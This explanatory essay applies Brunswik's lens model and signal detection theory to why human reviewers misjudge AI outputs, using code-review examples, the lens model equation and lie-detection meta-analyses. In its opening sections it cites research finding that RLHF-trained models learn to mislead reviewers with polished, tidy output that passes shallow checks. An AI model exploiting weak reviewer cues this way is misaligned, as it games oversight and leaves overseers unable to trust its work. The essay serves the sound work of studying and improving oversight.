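# Why human overseers misjudge AI outputs: a lens model analysis

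## What an overseer judges and what the lens model says about it

The lens model is a framework for studying how people judge things they cannot observe directly. The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed it to explain visual perception. Other researchers later applied it to medicine, weather forecasting, accounting and education, where people also have to infer a hidden state from visible signs. An overseer, a person who judges an AI output in order to approve, correct, rate or reject it, has the same problem. The overseer wants to know whether an answer is correct or honest, but can see only its wording, length and layout, and whatever a quick check turns up.

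In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, ten minutes to judge whether an AI-written program was correct. Each student saw the coding problem and the program, could run the program on test cases they wrote, and then stated how confident they were that it was correct. The study paid $9 for a fully confident verdict that was right and $1 for one that was wrong. In a pilot, reviewers mostly relied on two or three simple tests and left out awkward inputs such as very large numbers. Suppose one such reviewer reads comments that neatly explain each step, notices that the code is tidy, runs two small tests, sees both pass, and approves the program.

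The reviewer wants to know whether the program gives the right result on every input that the problem allows. In the lens model, this is the criterion, the true state that the overseer is trying to judge. Wen and colleagues could approximate the criterion with the unit tests that came with their problems, each of which runs a program on one input and compares the result with the known right answer. There were 34 tests per problem on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them. The reviewers did not have these unit tests and had to rely on cues, which are observable features of the output from which an overseer infers the criterion. Here the cues are the comments, the structure and the results of the two small tests. The reviewer's verdict is the judgment. If the reviewer approves the program and it later fails when given a large number, the approval was a false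 positive, a wrong output that the overseer accepted as correct.

### The lens

*Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues) compares the cues to a lens through which a person views an object. The model's diagram has the criterion on the left, the judgment on the right and a column of cues in between. Lines spread from the criterion to the cues and then converge on the judgment, as light from a point spreads across a glass lens and converges behind it. An arc over the top joins the criterion to the judgment and represents achievement, the model's measure of accuracy, which is the correlation between judgments and the criterion over many cases. The reviewer cannot observe the criterion directly, so everything they learn about the program comes through the cues.

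Fritz Heider, a colleague of Brunswik's in the late 1920s and early 1930s, had written about how light rays carry information from objects to the eye, and he drew the first version of the figure in a private notebook. Kaufmann and colleagues credit Heider with the concept and Brunswik with making experiment and measurement central to it. The figure was part of a larger theory, probabilistic functionalism, which holds that people and animals use nearby signs to act on distant things. In this theory, no sign is fully reliable, so people and animals learn to use several at once and to substitute one for another.

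Brunswik's student Kenneth Hammond extended the lens model from perception to professional judgment in 1955. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes one of the studies behind this work, in which ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. Four features of the responses served as cues, and each patient's score on a standard IQ test served as the criterion. Hammond proposed treating the clinician as "an instrument to be understood in terms of a probability model", whereas others had seen the clinician as a reader of instruments. The design carries over to code review almost unchanged, with program comments replacing the inkblot responses and unit tests replacing the IQ test.

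The lens has two sets of lines, one for cue validity and one for cue utilisation, and much of the method consists in keeping them separate. Cue validity is how strongly a cue is related to the criterion, such as whether programs with tidy comments are correct more often. Cue utilisation is how strongly the same cue is related to the judgment, in this case whether the reviewer approves those programs more often. Researchers usually express both as correlations, which range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation.

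Some invented figures show how much a cue's validity and utilisation can differ. A reviewer sees 100 programs, of which 60 are correct and 40 are wrong. Tidy comments appear in 45 of the correct programs and 30 of the wrong ones, which is three-quarters of each group, so they have no validity as a cue to correctness. If the reviewer still approves nearly every program with tidy comments and rejects nearly every program without them, the comments' utilisation is very high. All 60 correct programs pass the two small tests, and so do 25 of the wrong ones. Any program that fails is therefore wrong. Passing is what Brunswik called a fallible cue, because it makes a program more likely to be correct, but 25 of the 85 programs that pass are still wrong.

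Such numbers are mostly missing for real code reviewers. Wen and colleagues scored their reviewers' verdicts for accuracy but did not fit a lens model, so any claim about how much weight those reviewers gave to comments or structure is inferred from other evidence.

Brunswik called the left-hand lines "ecological validity", but most psychologists now use that phrase for how closely an experiment resembles everyday life. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, trace the shift to a confusion between two of Brunswik's ideas. One was the correlation between a cue and the thing it points to. The other was representative design, the rule that researchers should sample tasks and situations from the setting they want to draw conclusions about, just as they sample people from a population. Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*,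 defends both uses, arguing that the validity of the cues in an experiment determines how well it generalises. His argument has some merit, but "cue validity" is the safer term for the correlation, because how realistic a task is doesn't determine how informative its cues are.

A cue's validity can change with the setting. An admissions officer who has learned at a selective university how well school grades predict later results may misjudge their predictive value at a college that admits almost everyone, where grades vary over a different range. Similarly, someone who has spent years reviewing code from human colleagues may have learned, correctly, that careful comments go with careful work. If a model comments everything it writes, right or wrong, its comments would no longer indicate careful work, and the reviewer would have no sign of the change.

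### Wrong cues or weak cues

There are two obvious explanations for an overseer's bad judgements, one on each side of the lens. Hartwig and Bond (2011) named them in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail*, which studies why people are poor at spotting lies. Under the "wrong subjective cue hypothesis", people rely on signs that have little to do with the truth, so the fault lies in their beliefs and habits. Under the "weak objective cue hypothesis", the situation offers few valid signs, so even someone who used them perfectly would often be wrong. The evidence favours the weak cue hypothesis for lies, but the answer may differ for programs or essays.

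Accuracy figures alone are not enough to tell the two apart. In the example of the 100 invented programs, a reviewer who approves whatever has tidy comments accepts 30 of the 40 wrong programs, and one who approves whatever passes the two small tests accepts 25. A manager counting false positives would see that both reviewers miss most of the bugs, and might well give them the same training.

The course could raise the comment-reader's score from 55 right verdicts in 100 to 75 by getting that reviewer to switch from comments to tests. (Approving everything unread would have scored 60.) It would not make the tester more accurate, because the tester already uses the better cue. The tester needs more evidence, such as a third test with a very large input. If that test exposed 20 of the 25 wrong programs that had slipped through, the tester's score would rise to 95. The third test would not help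 the comment-reader, who never looks at test results.

So the diagnosis determines which remedy to fund. If people use the wrong cues, one can instruct them, give them feedback or hide the misleading feature. If the cues are weak, the task has to change, through more time, better tools, or outputs that are easier to check. Hartwig and Bond make the same point about lie detection, where judges would improve by relying on different signs if they use the wrong ones, but the task limits their accuracy if the signs are weak.

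Asking reviewers which cues they use is a poor way to find out. Hartwig and Bond warn that people may not know what drives their verdicts, and the cues they report may reflect a stereotype that has little effect on what they decide. A lens analysis instead estimates cue utilisation from the verdicts themselves. It also needs the truth about each case to estimate how well each cue predicts that truth.

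In a 1956 passage that Kaufmann and colleagues reprint, Brunswik attributed some error to the person "as an imperfect machine" but most of it to the undependable links between objects and cues. He was making a general claim about perception and behaviour, so we would need to measure whether it holds for any given kind of oversight.

Both explanations can be true at once, and there are other possibilities. People often give different verdicts on identical cues, and an overseer may pick up on something the researcher never measured. The lens model equation has a separate number for each of these factors.

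### Where overseers' verdicts go

The cues available to a human overseer depend on the form of oversight. In rating, a person reads an answer and scores it, or reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. In code review, the person can also run the output, which provides a kind of cue that an essay or a piece of medical advice does not. A third form is checking the work of an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by editing files, running commands or sending messages. The criterion is broader here because it covers both whether the agent did what the user wanted and whether it did anything along the way that the user would have forbidden. The overseer can consult the agent's closing report, a log of its actions and the changed files. When the log is long, the overseer may read only the report in full.

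Developers train models on many of these verdicts, and the standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first collect people's judgments of a model's outputs, then fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. Finally, they adjust the original model so that its outputs score highly with the reward model, which replaces the raters because paying people to judge every output produced in training would be too expensive. Wen and colleagues distinguish three easily confused quantities: whether an output is correct, how a person with limited time rates it, and what score it receives in training. In their programming task, correctness meant passing all the unit tests, and the human rating was a reviewer's verdict after ten minutes. They had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model, so they imitated the reviewers with a rule that gave credit to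 any program that passed the two simplest tests. Training optimizes the score, and developers hope that correctness will improve with it. If raters favour a feature that has no validity, a reward model fitted to their ratings is likely to favour it too.

Ratings are usually comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, describes a common format in which raters mark their preference between answers A and B on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties, and then reduced each rating to a choice of one answer over the other before fitting the reward model. Apps also collect thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from users.

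AI systems now supply much of this feedback. In *Lecture 7* of a course based on the book, Lambert puts the price of one human preference at between $1 and $10 or more, and the price of one from a model at less than a cent. The leading laboratories still use human preference data and treat it as a competitive advantage.

Preference data records which answer a rater chose but not whether it was correct, so it lacks the criterion that a full lens analysis needs. Lambert notes that the chosen answer need only be better than the alternatives shown, and sometimes every answer shown is wrong. Hammond had the same problem in the 1950s, when he studied clinicians who used psychological tests to judge how patients would respond to surgical anaesthesia. He had no objective outcome, so he could compare the clinicians with each other but could not say how accurate they were. Dhami and Mumpower call this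 a single-system design because it covers only the judge's half of the lens, and they report Hammond's later remark that it had become the most widely used version of the model. A researcher who has only ratings can find, for example, that raters prefer longer answers, but must check separately how often the longer answers are correct to know whether the raters are wrong to prefer them.

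## How the lens model equation splits a judge's errors

A full lens analysis needs three things for every output: the overseer's judgment, the truth, and a record of the cues. In 1964 Hursch, Hammond and Hursch published a way of breaking the correlation between judgments and truth into parts. Later that year Tucker, in a three-page note, gave it the form that researchers use today:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

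The term on the left, r_a, is achievement. Predictability, R_e, is how well the measured cues predict the criterion when weighted optimally. Consistency, R_s, is how well the same cues predict the judgments. Matching, G, is the correlation between those two sets of predictions. Unmodelled agreement, C, is the correlation between what the cues leave unexplained in the criterion and what they leave unexplained in the judgments. R_e is low if weak cues cause an overseer's errors, and G is low if the overseer relies on the wrong cues.

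### Two regressions on the same cues

In a hypothetical study, a reviewer reads 200 AI answers and gives each a rating, Y_s, from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to be correct. An answer key gives the truth, Y_e, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A research assistant records several cues for every answer, X₁ to X_k, such as its length, the number of sources it cites and how confident its wording is. Rescaling Y_e and Y_s to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 simplifies the algebra without changing any correlation.

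A linear regression finds the weights that bring a weighted sum of the cues as close as possible to a target, by making the total squared error as small as it can be. The researcher runs one regression with the truth as the target and another with the rating as the target:

Y_e = P_e + U_e, where P_e = b₁X₁ + … + b_kX_k

Y_s = P_s + U_s, where P_s = w₁X₁ + … + w_kX_k

P_e is the cue-based prediction of the truth, and P_s is the cue-based prediction of the rating. U_e and U_s are the residuals, the parts of the truth and the rating that the cues don't explain. The weights b relate the cues to correctness, and the weights w relate them to this reviewer's ratings.

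Since Y_e and Y_s both have a standard deviation of 1, their correlation equals their covariance, which is the average of their product. Putting the two regressions into that product gives four pieces:

r_a = cov(P_e, P_s) + cov(P_e, U_s) + cov(U_e, P_s) + cov(U_e, U_s)

The two middle pieces are zero. A least-squares residual is uncorrelated with every cue in its regression, because if it were correlated with a cue, changing that cue's weight would have reduced the error further. It is therefore uncorrelated with any weighted sum of those cues, including both P_e and P_s. This step fails if the two regressions use different cues. *Components of Correlation and Extensions of the Lens Model Equation* (Stewart, 1976) extends the equation to that case.

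A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. The correlation between P_e and P_s is G, and the correlation between U_e and U_s is C. The regression divides the variance of Y_e, which is 1, into R_e² for the prediction and 1 − R_e² for the residual, so P_e has a standard deviation of R_e and U_e has one of √(1 − R_e²). On the judge's side, the standard deviations are R_s and √(1 − R_s²). So cov(P_e, P_s) equals G·R_e·R_s, and cov(U_e, U_s) equals C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²). Adding these two covariances gives the equation. It is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any set of ratings in the sample used to fit the regressions, however the reviewer arrived at them.

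### An invented reviewer

Suppose the regressions for this reviewer give an R_e of .70, an R_s of .80, a G of .50 and a C of .10. The cue-based part of the equation is .50 × .70 × .80, or .28. The unmodelled part is .10 × .71 × .60, or about .04. Achievement is therefore about .32. The other rows of the table change one number at a time.

| Case | G | R_e | R_s | C | r_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
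| Reviewer as observed | .50 | .70 | .80 | .10 | .32 |
| Better matching | .90 | .70 | .80 | .10 | .55 |
| More predictive cues | .50 | .90 | .80 | .10 | .39 |
| Perfect consistency | .50 | .70 | 1.00 | none | .35 |
| More unmodelled agreement | .50 | .70 | .80 | .50 | .49 |

Matching (G) had the most room to improve, so teaching this reviewer which cues to trust would help most. The same training would help little for a reviewer with a G of .95 and an R_e of .30.

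Perfect consistency would raise the reviewer's accuracy only from .32 to .35. The cue-based part rises from .28 to .35, but ratings that follow the measured cues exactly leave no residual, so the reviewer loses the .04 that came from noticing other things. Accuracy is the same if a formula with the reviewer's own weights replaces the reviewer, which psychologists call bootstrapping. The formula's accuracy is G·R_e.

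The row for more predictive cues assumes that the reviewer uses the new evidence as well, or as badly, as the old. If a company adds an automatic fact-checker and the reviewer ignores it, R_e may rise to .90, but the ratings and r_a stay the same. With R_s and C unchanged, G would fall to about .41. Better evidence can therefore shift the source of error from weak cues to the reviewer's reliance on the wrong cues.

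### Running a study

Representative design here calls for a random sample of the outputs that the overseer will see in practice, including mistakes. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues complain that many studies cite Brunswik but skip this step. Artificial answers are tempting because they let experimenters vary length and number of sources independently, which makes the weights much easier to estimate. But if long answers usually cite more sources, the experiment measures how people judge outputs unlike those they see at work.

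The criterion must come from a source independent of the reviewer and must be accurate. Suppose 60% of the answers are correct and the answer key mislabels one answer in twenty at random. A true R_e of .70 would then appear as about .63, while G and R_s would barely change, so the analyst could mistake errors in the key for weak cues. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, corrected 31 earlier studies for measurement error and similar faults, such as reducing a graded outcome to two categories. The corrections raised the values of the lens components.

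Next, a person or program has to code the cues. The coder should not see the ratings or the answer key, because knowing either may affect what gets counted as "confident wording".

Policy capturing means estimating a judge's cue weights from many of their judgments. It works best when done separately for each person. If one reviewer rewards long answers and another penalises them, the average weight on length could be zero even though both rely on it heavily. It also requires many judgments per reviewer. With ten cues and only 50 answers, a reviewer who rated at random would still get an R_s of about .45, because a regression with that many weights always fits some noise.

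Cross-validation guards against this. The researcher estimates the weights on some of the answers and tests how well they predict the ratings of the rest. A simpler safeguard is a shrunken R, which subtracts the fit expected from chance. Hartwig and Bond accepted only shrunken values for their lens analysis and excluded studies in which researchers had chosen cues by looking at which ones worked. After either correction, the equation no longer balances exactly, because it is an identity only in the sample used to fit the weights.

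Significance tests are a poor guide to which cues a judge used. Beckstead (2007), in *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment*, criticises researchers who count a cue as used whenever its weight is statistically significant. Significance depends partly on how many cues and cases the study has. A reviewer who judges every answer the same way could therefore seem to use two cues after 50 answers and five after 500.

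### What people usually score

Karelaia and Hogarth's working paper, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007), collected lens studies published between 1954 and 2006. It covers 259 task environments, in which an average of 19 people made 88 judgments each. Mean achievement was .55, with an R_e of .79, an R_s of .80 and a G of .81. The published version (2008) covers 249 environments, and Hartwig and Bond give its averages as .56 for achievement, .80 for R_e, .81 for R_s and .80 for G, all within .01 of the working paper's.

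Multiplying the published averages for R_e, R_s and G gives .52, a little below the .56 average for achievement. Unmodelled agreement accounts for some of the gap. The average of the products can also differ from the product of the averages, and in the working paper, environments with better matching tended to have higher consistency too.

None of these studies involved reviewing a language model's output, so the averages are only a point of comparison. The studies with more than three cues are closer to the overseer's task, since an AI answer has many more than three observable features. Mean matching in those studies was .71, against .88 in studies with two or three cues. Experts did no better than novices on achievement. Once Karelaia and Hogarth allowed for differences between the tasks, experts were more consistent but didn't match the environment any better. If that carries over to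 AI oversight, which nobody has shown, hiring specialists would make ratings steadier but wouldn't lead reviewers to rely on better cues.

Across all the environments, achievement correlated most strongly with matching (.77), then with consistency (.52) and least with predictability, R_e (.40). Weak cues can still limit achievement. R_e was high in most of these tasks, but in lie detection, where it is low, it is the main constraint. Achievement also varied widely between studies. Among those that Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann list, 13 executives, managers and salespeople predicted *Time* magazine's advertising sales with an achievement of .75. Three pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease from 193 biopsy slides, and their ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived.

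In the working paper, formulas built from people's own weights would have reached .64 on average, compared with .55 for the people themselves, a larger gain than the invented reviewer's. Karelaia and Hogarth point out that we can learn how well such formulas perform only by testing them on new cases.

### Where the numbers can mislead

When cues are correlated, G can be high even if the reviewer relies on the wrong one. Suppose correctness depends only on how many checked facts an answer contains, the reviewer looks only at length, and the two cues correlate at .90. G would then also be .90, and the reviewer would seem to have nearly the right policy. If a new model's long answers contain no more checked facts than its short ones, the correlation and G both fall to zero, even though the reviewer still judges only by length.

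In *Comments on the “Lens Model” Equation and Analysis of Multiple-Cue Judgment Tasks* (1973) and later work, Castellan examined matching mathematically and argued for caution in interpreting G. Karelaia and Hogarth found little sign of the problem in their data. As they partly concede, their data could hardly have shown it, because most of the laboratory studies used uncorrelated cues. The cues in every field study were correlated to some degree, as the cues in AI answers surely are.

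Cues the analyst missed can affect both C and R_s. If a reviewer spots impossible dates that nobody coded, and those dates go with wrong answers, the reviewer's skill shows up in C. If the reviewer also dislikes a certain font, which has nothing to do with correctness, that preference lowers R_s, and the reviewer looks erratic while applying a steady rule. R_s is therefore not a pure measure of reliability, although researchers often describe it as one. Showing reviewers the same case twice helps to separate inconsistency from steady use of a missed cue. In one study that Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann list, nine physicians judged 280 patient cases and 60 repeats.

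C is small on average, .05 in the working paper, but that figure is partly assumed. Many of the experiments reported no value, and Karelaia and Hogarth entered zero for them, which they considered reasonable for tasks with artificial data. C averaged .13 where people had to find or assess the cues, as an overseer does, and .03 where the experimenter supplied the values. Setting C to zero also distorts the other terms. An analyst who did so, knowing the invented reviewer's r_a, R_e and R_s, would calculate G as .58 when it is .50.

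Straight-line weights can miss a rule entirely. If a reviewer distrusts both very short and very long answers, length could have a weight of zero while driving many of the ratings. Another reviewer may care about confident wording only when an answer cites no sources. Adding squared length, or the product of two cues, to both regressions can capture such rules, and the equation still holds. But the extra terms mean more weights to estimate from the same number of judgments, and they make it hard to tell how important any single cue is. People may also switch cues from case to case, as Brunswik thought, and one fixed set of weights per person can't represent that.

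A large weight also doesn't prove that a cue caused the verdict. Long answers may get high ratings because they tend to include their working, a feature the analyst didn't code. In that case, shortening them without removing any steps would leave the ratings unchanged. An analyst can test for this by editing only one feature and comparing the ratings. Policy capturing produces what psychologists call a paramorphic model, which reproduces a person's judgments without necessarily following the same mental steps. Such a model can predict what a reviewer will approve, but it is a poor basis for deciding which feature to hide from them.

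The most awkward objection is that the criterion itself may be wrong. In one study on Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann's list, 13 physicians rated the severity of heart failure, and the criterion was another physician's opinion. Their achievement of .62 measures their agreement with that physician, who may have been mistaken. The same problem arises whenever an expert panel supplies the criterion for an AI-written essay or a piece of advice. If the panel shares the reviewer's weakness for polished prose, polish will appear to be a valid cue and the reviewer will appear accurate. A researcher can repeat the left-hand regression with a different criterion, such as whether the advice worked, to check whether the diagnosis holds. When no defensible criterion exists, the researcher has to fall back on a single-system design.

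### Leniency that a correlation cannot detect

If the invented reviewer had rated every answer 20 points higher, r_a would still be .32, because a correlation depends on how the ratings vary around their average. G, R_e, R_s and C would also stay the same. But the increase can matter a great deal in practice. If a company publishes every answer rated 50 or higher, answers that used to score 35 would now be published.

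Signal detection theory, a framework from the study of perception, measures sensitivity and bias separately. In this theory, an overseer reaches a verdict by comparing the evidence for an output with a threshold. Sensitivity is the ability to tell good outputs from bad ones, and bias is the tendency to give one verdict more than the other, which depends on where the threshold lies. (Textbooks often call the threshold the "criterion", a term that means something different in the lens model.) Calculating both measures requires only H, the share of correct outputs that the overseer accepts, and F, the share of wrong outputs that the overseer accepts.

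sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(.50) is 0, z(.84) is about 1 and z(.31) is about −.5. A negative c means the overseer leans towards accepting. The formulas assume that the evidence for correct outputs and the evidence for wrong ones follow normal curves of equal width. If they don't, d′ can change when the threshold does.

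Suppose two reviewers each see 100 answers, 60 correct and 40 wrong. A neutral reviewer accepts 69% of the correct answers and 31% of the wrong ones. A lenient reviewer accepts 84% of the correct answers and 50% of the wrong ones. Both have a d′ of about 1, but c is 0 for the neutral reviewer and −.5 for the lenient one. The lenient reviewer accepts 20 wrong answers and the neutral reviewer about 12. Accuracy and correlation with the truth barely reflect this difference. The neutral reviewer gives about 69 right verdicts and the lenient reviewer about 70, and their verdicts correlate with the truth at .38 and .37.

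Correlations also depend on how common mistakes are. If 95% of the answers were correct, the neutral reviewer's correlation would fall from .38 to .18 with no change in H, F or d′. A reviewer could therefore seem to get worse just because the AI had improved. This is another reason to sample outputs at their natural error rate and to report d′ alongside r_a.

Laubrock (2026) applies both frameworks to language models as judges in *Represented but misread*, and points out that bias, a general lean towards one answer, shifts all verdicts alike and so cannot push sensitivity below zero. A judge who accepts wrong outputs more often than correct ones must be reading some of the evidence backwards. In the lens equation, a clearly negative r_a usually goes with a negative G, which means the judge's policy ranks outputs in roughly the opposite order to the best policy.

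When ratings state a probability, the lens analysis can be extended to include bias again. Stewart and Lusk (1994), in *Seven components of judgmental forecasting skill*, broke down a score that compares a forecaster's squared errors with those of someone who always states the base rate. The score equals r_a² minus two penalties, one for ratings that spread too widely or too narrowly and one for an average that is too high or too low. Suppose the invented reviewer's ratings spread by the right amount and 60% of the answers are correct. An r_a of .32 gives a score of .10 if the average rating is right. If every rating is 20 points too high, the penalty is .20² ÷ (.60 × .40), or .17, and the score falls to −.06, which means the reviewer's ratings would be worse than a rating of 60% for every answer.

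How lenient an overseer should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Correlations rest on squared error, which counts a rating that is too high the same as one that is equally too low, and Karelaia and Hogarth warn that this may not suit real settings. If approving a wrong program does nine times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the overseer should approve only when at least 90% sure the program is correct. An overseer who did this would be doing the job properly, despite rejecting many correct programs and having a c well above zero.

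## Lie detection, where the truth leaves few signs

Lie detection is the best-known case of people judging badly because the cues are weak. In a typical experiment, some volunteers (senders) lie or tell the truth about an opinion or something they have seen, and others watch the recordings and decide who lied. The experimenter tells the senders which to do and so, unlike most overseers of AI, knows the criterion exactly.

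*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 reports written between 1941 and 2005. The 24,483 judges assessed statements that typically lasted 52 seconds, without special training or equipment such as a polygraph. On average, they classified 54% of statements correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Group averages ranged from 31% to 73% across the studies. People whose jobs are supposed to make them good at spotting lies did no better than anyone else.

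### How 54% accuracy and a correlation of .21 fit together

Hartwig and Bond express the accuracy of lie judgments as a correlation of .21, a figure they took from Bond and DePaulo. It looks too high. Judges believed 61.3% of the truths and 52.4% of the lies, and at those rates the correlation between single yes-or-no verdicts and the truth is only about .09.

The two figures use different scales. For each group of judges, Bond and DePaulo took the difference between the percentage of truths and the percentage of lies that the judges believed, which averages about nine points, and divided it by a standard deviation, usually the spread between judges. Each judge typically rated 16 statements, and a percentage over 16 verdicts varies much less than a single verdict does, so dividing by the spread between judges gives a larger figure. If the judges' percentages had a standard deviation of 22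 points, a nine-point gap would be a difference (d) of about .40 standard deviations, which is close to the average they found. The usual conversion, r = d ÷ √(d² + 4), turns a d of .40 into a correlation of about .20, and pooling the studies' correlations gave .21.

Bond and DePaulo note that about 60% of the effects social psychologists study are smaller than the effect they found for lie detection. That is a fair reply to the claim that people cannot detect lies at all, but someone deciding whether to believe a single statement should go by the 54% accuracy rate.

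### What people say they look for, and what their verdicts follow

Most people who explain how they spot a liar mention the eyes. Hartwig and Bond cite a survey of 58 countries in which the most common belief about lying in 51 of them was that it is linked to gaze. People also say that liars fidget, shift their posture and stumble over words.

Hartwig and Bond checked such reports against people's actual verdicts. Their paper contains four meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. The first covers 153 groups of senders and correlates 66 cues with how deceptive the judges thought each sender was. The table compares some of these correlations with the same cues' correlations with actual lying, using data that DePaulo and colleagues pooled in 2003. A minus sign means more of the cue goes with honesty.

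| Cue | Correlation with a verdict of lying | Correlation with actual lying |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker seems competent | −.59 | −.02 |
| Speaker seems ambivalent | .49 | .19 |
| Story is plausible | −.47 | −.11 |
| Speaker sounds uncertain | .43 | .14 |
| Account is detailed | −.37 | −.20 |
| Speaker seems nervous | .30 | .12 |
| Speaker averts their gaze | .28 | .05 |
| Speaker makes eye contact | −.15 | .00 |

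Gaze influences verdicts somewhat, but 30 of the 66 cues influence them more. Judges mostly disbelieve people who seem incompetent or ambivalent, or whose story seems implausible. Few people mention these signs when a researcher asks how they spot lies.

The second meta-analysis compared each cue's link to lying with its link to judges' verdicts. Across 57 cues, the two correlated at .59, so the cues that best indicate lying also tend to influence judges most. The cues are much more strongly linked to verdicts (.25 on average) than to lying (.09). Hartwig and Bond found no cue that people clearly took as a sign of lying when it indicated honesty, or the reverse. For 22 of the 57 cues, the link to verdicts differed significantly from the link to lying, but after they adjusted for the general difference in strength, only arm movements still differed significantly.

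Competence influences verdicts more than any other cue in the list, but it has almost no relation to actual lying. The estimate for lying comes from only 90 senders, which is too few to rule out a modest relation.

The two columns come from different studies, so the match between them could partly reflect differences in how researchers ran those studies. The third meta-analysis avoids this problem by using 25 groups of senders for which the same researchers measured both. The average correlation rose to .72, with a range from −.68 to .97, and judges were more accurate where the match was closer. Relying on the right cues therefore helps, and in most studies people already do so to a large extent.

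### What perfect use of the cues would achieve

For the fourth meta-analysis, Hartwig and Bond collected studies that had combined several cues. In 59 groups of senders, the cues predicted lying with an R_e of .36. In 30 groups, they predicted the judges' verdicts with an R_s of .63. With achievement at .21 and unmodelled agreement (C) set to zero, the lens equation becomes:

.21 = .36 × .63 × .93

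The last number is matching, G. Matching and predictability both average about .80 in other tasks. In lie detection, matching is higher than that and predictability is less than half as high.

By the same equation, learning to weight the cues perfectly would raise the correlation between judges' verdicts and the truth from .21 to only .23 if they stayed as inconsistent as before. Applying their present weights with perfect consistency would raise it to .33. Doing both would raise it to .36, which is R_e, the highest correlation anyone can get from these cues. If the evidence for lies and for truths follows normal curves of equal width, a correlation of .36 means about 65% correct.

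The G of .93 is less certain than the .36. Hartwig and Bond could not calculate G from individual studies, so they divided .21 by the product of .36 and .63. An error in any of those three numbers would affect G. One sentence in their paper gives .34 and .61 instead of .36 and .63, which would make G 1.01, and a correlation can't exceed 1.

Setting C to zero also inflates G, as it did for the invented reviewer. In a footnote, Hartwig and Bond try values of C from .02 to .06, a range they took from Karelaia and Hogarth, and G falls to between .73 and .86. Even these values of G may be too high, because someone watching a video has to find the cues, and C averaged .13 in tasks of that kind. With C at .13, G would be about .51, and perfect matching would raise achievement from .21 to about .32.

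Another problem is that the inputs describe different kinds of judgment. The .21 depends on the spread between judges, but the .63 comes partly from studies that pooled many judges' verdicts on each sender. Pooling averages out individual inconsistency, so the R_s of a single judge is probably lower.

These doubts don't affect the .36. The .59 and .72 from the second and third meta-analyses don't depend on the division either. The evidence that the cues are weak is therefore stronger than the evidence that people use them almost perfectly.

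### Higher stakes and fading cues

Some legal professionals and psychologists reject the laboratory findings because a student telling a harmless lie has nothing to fear. They believe a liar with a lot to lose feels guilt or fear that shows in the face and voice.

Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, tested this idea on 144 groups of senders. In 16 of the groups, the senders had a strong motive to be believed, usually because they were covering up a crime. Combinations of cues predicted lying with an R of .55 in those groups and .54 where senders had no special motive. Neither strong emotion nor using students made a significant difference. A likely reason motive mattered so little is that an innocent suspect is as anxious to be believed as a guilty one, so the pressure changes how both behave.

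Bond and DePaulo's data partly support the critics. Judges believed 53% of statements in studies with motivated senders and 57% in other studies, but they were no better at telling lies from truths when senders were motivated. In experiments that varied motivation directly, though, motivated senders' lies were slightly easier to spot (d = .17). The critics may be right about a small effect, but it would not change the overall conclusion.

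The 2014 analysis found an overall predictability of .52, well above the earlier .36. Much of the difference is statistical, because the .36 comes from values shrunk to correct for overfitting, while the .52 is uncorrected. Hartwig and Bond estimated that the equations behind the .52 would reach .42 on new statements, or about 68% correct. That is 14 percentage points better than people do, but the equations require known lies told in similar circumstances, which someone meeting a stranger does not have.

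Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, doubts that any set of cues works across situations. A meta-analysis from 1981 found that vocal pitch separated lies from truths by 2.26 standard deviations. By 2003, the effect of pitch had fallen to .21, and that of pupil dilation had fallen from 1.49 to .39. The most-studied cues also tend to have the smallest effects. Eye contact, for example, has an effect of .01 across 32 studies. Levine blames overfitting, because researchers in this field seldom cross-validate their equations.

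Some cues even go with lying in one setting and honesty in another. In a 2005 experiment by Levine and colleagues, judges who had learned four signs of lying from the research literature did worse than judges with no training. The researchers coded the recordings and found that three of the four signs went with honesty in them. The recordings showed only two people, and the differences between those people were much larger than the differences between their lies and their truths.

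This matters for the estimate of .42, which Hartwig and Bond calculated from the average R, sample size and number of cues. The calculation corrects for luck in fitting the weights, but not for cues that indicate lying in one study and honesty in the next. If Levine is right, predictability is below .42 for a new speaker in a new situation. G would also mean less, because judges would have no stable pattern to match.

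### The presumption of honesty

Levine's truth-default theory holds that people believe what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious. Researchers call the resulting tendency truth bias, which *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) defines as the probability of judging a message true whether or not it is. Bond and DePaulo's figures show this bias, with judges believing 57% of statements although usually only half were true. In signal detection terms, the average d′ was .24, and the rates at which judges believed truths and lies give a c of about −.17, a mild bias towards believing.

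Judges' tendency to believe or disbelieve people varied between studies more than their ability to tell lies from truths did. In studies where judges caught more of the lies, they usually disbelieved more of the truths as well (the rates of correct verdicts on lies and on truths correlated at −.53). A researcher who counted only the lies caught could easily mistake suspicion for skill. The .21 is a correlation, so we can learn almost nothing about this tendency from it.

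Presuming honesty is often sensible. If 95 statements in 100 are true, someone who believes everything is right 95 times, while a judge with the average laboratory hit rates is right about 61 times. But the person who believes everything catches none of the five lies, and an overseer may be there only to catch them.

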